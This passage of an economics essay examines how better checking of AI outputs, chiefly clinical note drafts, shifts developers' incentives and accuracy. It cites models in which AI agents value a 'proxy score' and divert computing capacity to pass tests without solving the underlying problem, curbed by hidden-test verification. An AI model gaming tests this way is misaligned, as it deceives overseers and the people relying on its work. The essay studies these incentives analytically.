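Corrections can also make a system worse. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters in which a clinician had edited an AI draft. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that nothing in the model's input supported. A clinician might have added a new laboratory result. The addition may be correct, but a model trained to produce such details without having seen the result learns to invent them.

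The researchers tested this on three small models that summarise hospital stays, using simulated edits based on summaries written by clinicians. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. When the researchers removed the unsupported additions from the edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records.

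How useful a correction is to the developer depends on whether the machine could have reached the corrected answer from its own input. A physician who knows something about the patient that the machine doesn't can therefore make a better decision while producing worse training data.

In both company cases, the developer and the users belonged to the same organisation. An outside developer needs its customers to share their corrections, which privacy rules may prevent. Customers may also prefer to keep their corrections to themselves, because records of verified outcomes are a valuable asset, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In that paper's account, software can automate a check, but only such records can define what counts as correct.

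### Which faults the developer removes

Average accuracy can fall while the faults that do the most damage become rarer. Suppose faults come in several kinds. Kind i appears in a share fᵢ of outputs, the checker catches it at a rate of mᵢ, and each missed fault does harm Hᵢ. The expected loss is the sum over all kinds of

fᵢ(1 − mᵢ)Hᵢ

A developer that pays for this harm saves (1 − mᵢ)Hᵢ by preventing one fault of kind i. If checkers get better at finding invented references but not at noticing misread test results, preventing misread results becomes more valuable relative to preventing invented references.

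For example, suppose misread results and invented references do the same harm, and physicians catch 20% of each. The developer has a fixed budget, which is enough to remove 10 faults of each kind per 1,000 outputs. Each further reduction costs more than the last, and the total cost depends on the sum of the squares of the two reductions. A new tool then lets physicians catch 90% of the invented references. Preventing a misread result is now worth eight times as much as preventing an invented reference, so the developer's best response is to remove 14 misread results and fewer than 2 invented references per 1,000 outputs.

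The system removes only about 16 faults in total instead of 20, so its average accuracy falls. But given the new catch rates, its changed priorities prevent about 11.4 missed faults instead of 9. A buyer who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the system had got worse.

This gain depends on the fixed budget. A developer free to adjust its spending would keep removing 10 misread results, because removing them is worth as much as before, and would spend less on invented references. Better checking would then lower accuracy on references without raising it on results. A fixed budget is realistic in the short run, when a company has a given number of engineers, but less so over several years.

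The developer also has to know which faults its customers miss, but their corrections include only the faults they caught. Learning from corrections therefore makes the faults that checkers already catch the cheapest to remove, even though liability makes it most valuable to remove the ones they miss. A developer can find the missed faults by tracking outcomes or having specialists re-examine a sample of approved outputs. Checking tools that share the machine's weaknesses make the problem worse, which is why *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends independent checks.

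### When passing the check is the goal

The developer's priorities reverse if it gains from passing checks and doesn't bear the harm from faults. Preventing a fault of kind i is then worth mᵢ times the penalty for getting caught. With catch rates of 90% and 20% and equal penalties, preventing an invented reference is worth 4.5 times as much to the developer as preventing a misread result. Better checking raises accuracy on the faults that checkers can find, but it draws effort away from those they can't, which are the most likely to reach the patient.

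A machine can have the same incentive if its training rewards apparent success. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a "proxy score". An agent can raise the score by diverting capacity from useful work, for example to pass a test without solving the underlying problem.

The firm's owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the score harder to earn dishonestly. This increases useful work because it makes pretending less rewarding. With verification effort e, the score's weight in the agent's decisions falls to exp(−e) of its original level. In Pinter's numerical example, owners choose an effort of about 0.81, which reduces the weight by 56%. The agents still divert 37% of their capacity, but by the same formulas they would divert 62% without verification.

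Pinter finds that owners may buy too much or too little verification, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Diversion in one firm raises the risk of a loss that hits all of them, which leads owners to buy too little. But when every firm verifies more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete for more workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents back towards diversion. Each owner takes wages as given and so overestimates what verification will achieve. Without the shared risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much.

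Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off, provided the feedback between diversion and risk isn't too strong. If the shared risk stayed the same, the firms would have less capacity but waste less of it, so useful output would hardly change. The benefit comes from the fall in diversion, which lowers the risk. This result applies to a whole economy with a fixed supply of labour, so the argument about wages gives a single hospital no reason to verify less.

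A developer can also profit from helping its customers pass somebody else's check. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who use AI to write application letters and employers who can also set supervised work trials. In one case, the AI provider responds to longer trials by lowering the quality of the letters so that weaker applicants remain willing to apply, which cancels part of what the employer learns from the trials. Requiring a minimum amount of testing can even leave the employer knowing less, if it leads the provider to serve weak applicants instead of strong ones. Quality here means how impressive a letter is, not whether its contents are sound, but the example still shows that a developer may respond very differently to better checking when its customers are the ones being checked.

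### Conditions to look for

Many of these conditions are visible from outside the developer, or at least to its larger customers.

| What to look at | Better checking tends to lower accuracy if | Better checking tends to raise accuracy if |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Most potential customers already use the system | Many stay away because they cannot check it well enough |
| Current catch rate | Customers already catch most faults | Customers catch few faults |
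| Missed faults | Most come to light, and the developer pays for them | Most never come to light |
| Caught faults | Customers correct them and renew anyway | Customers switch, or the contract sets a penalty |
| Corrections | They stay with the customer, or rest on facts the machine never had | They reach the developer, and the machine could have got them right |
| Tests | A system can pass them without doing the work well | Passing requires doing the work well |

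The row on caught faults probably matters most for established products. New customers and cheaper improvements help only if the developer gains from accuracy, and liability for missed faults provides little gain when customers catch most faults. A contract can change this by making the developer pay for each fault the customer catches and documents. The developer then has more reason to invest in accuracy as the catch rate rises, and the customer has a reason to keep checking. The payment has to be small enough that customers don't profit from finding faults in an otherwise useful system, and both sides need a way to settle disputes over what counts as a fault.

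Software that drafts clinical notes shows how the conditions can conflict. Clinicians read and edit the drafts as part of their normal work, so the developer may receive thousands of corrections, and nobody will ever discover many of the errors that clinicians miss. Both favour higher accuracy. But many of the edits add facts the software never had, and a clinic that is used to correcting drafts may not think of changing its supplier. If clinics renewed their contracts only after comparing how much editing each product needed, better checking would be much more likely to make the drafts more accurate.
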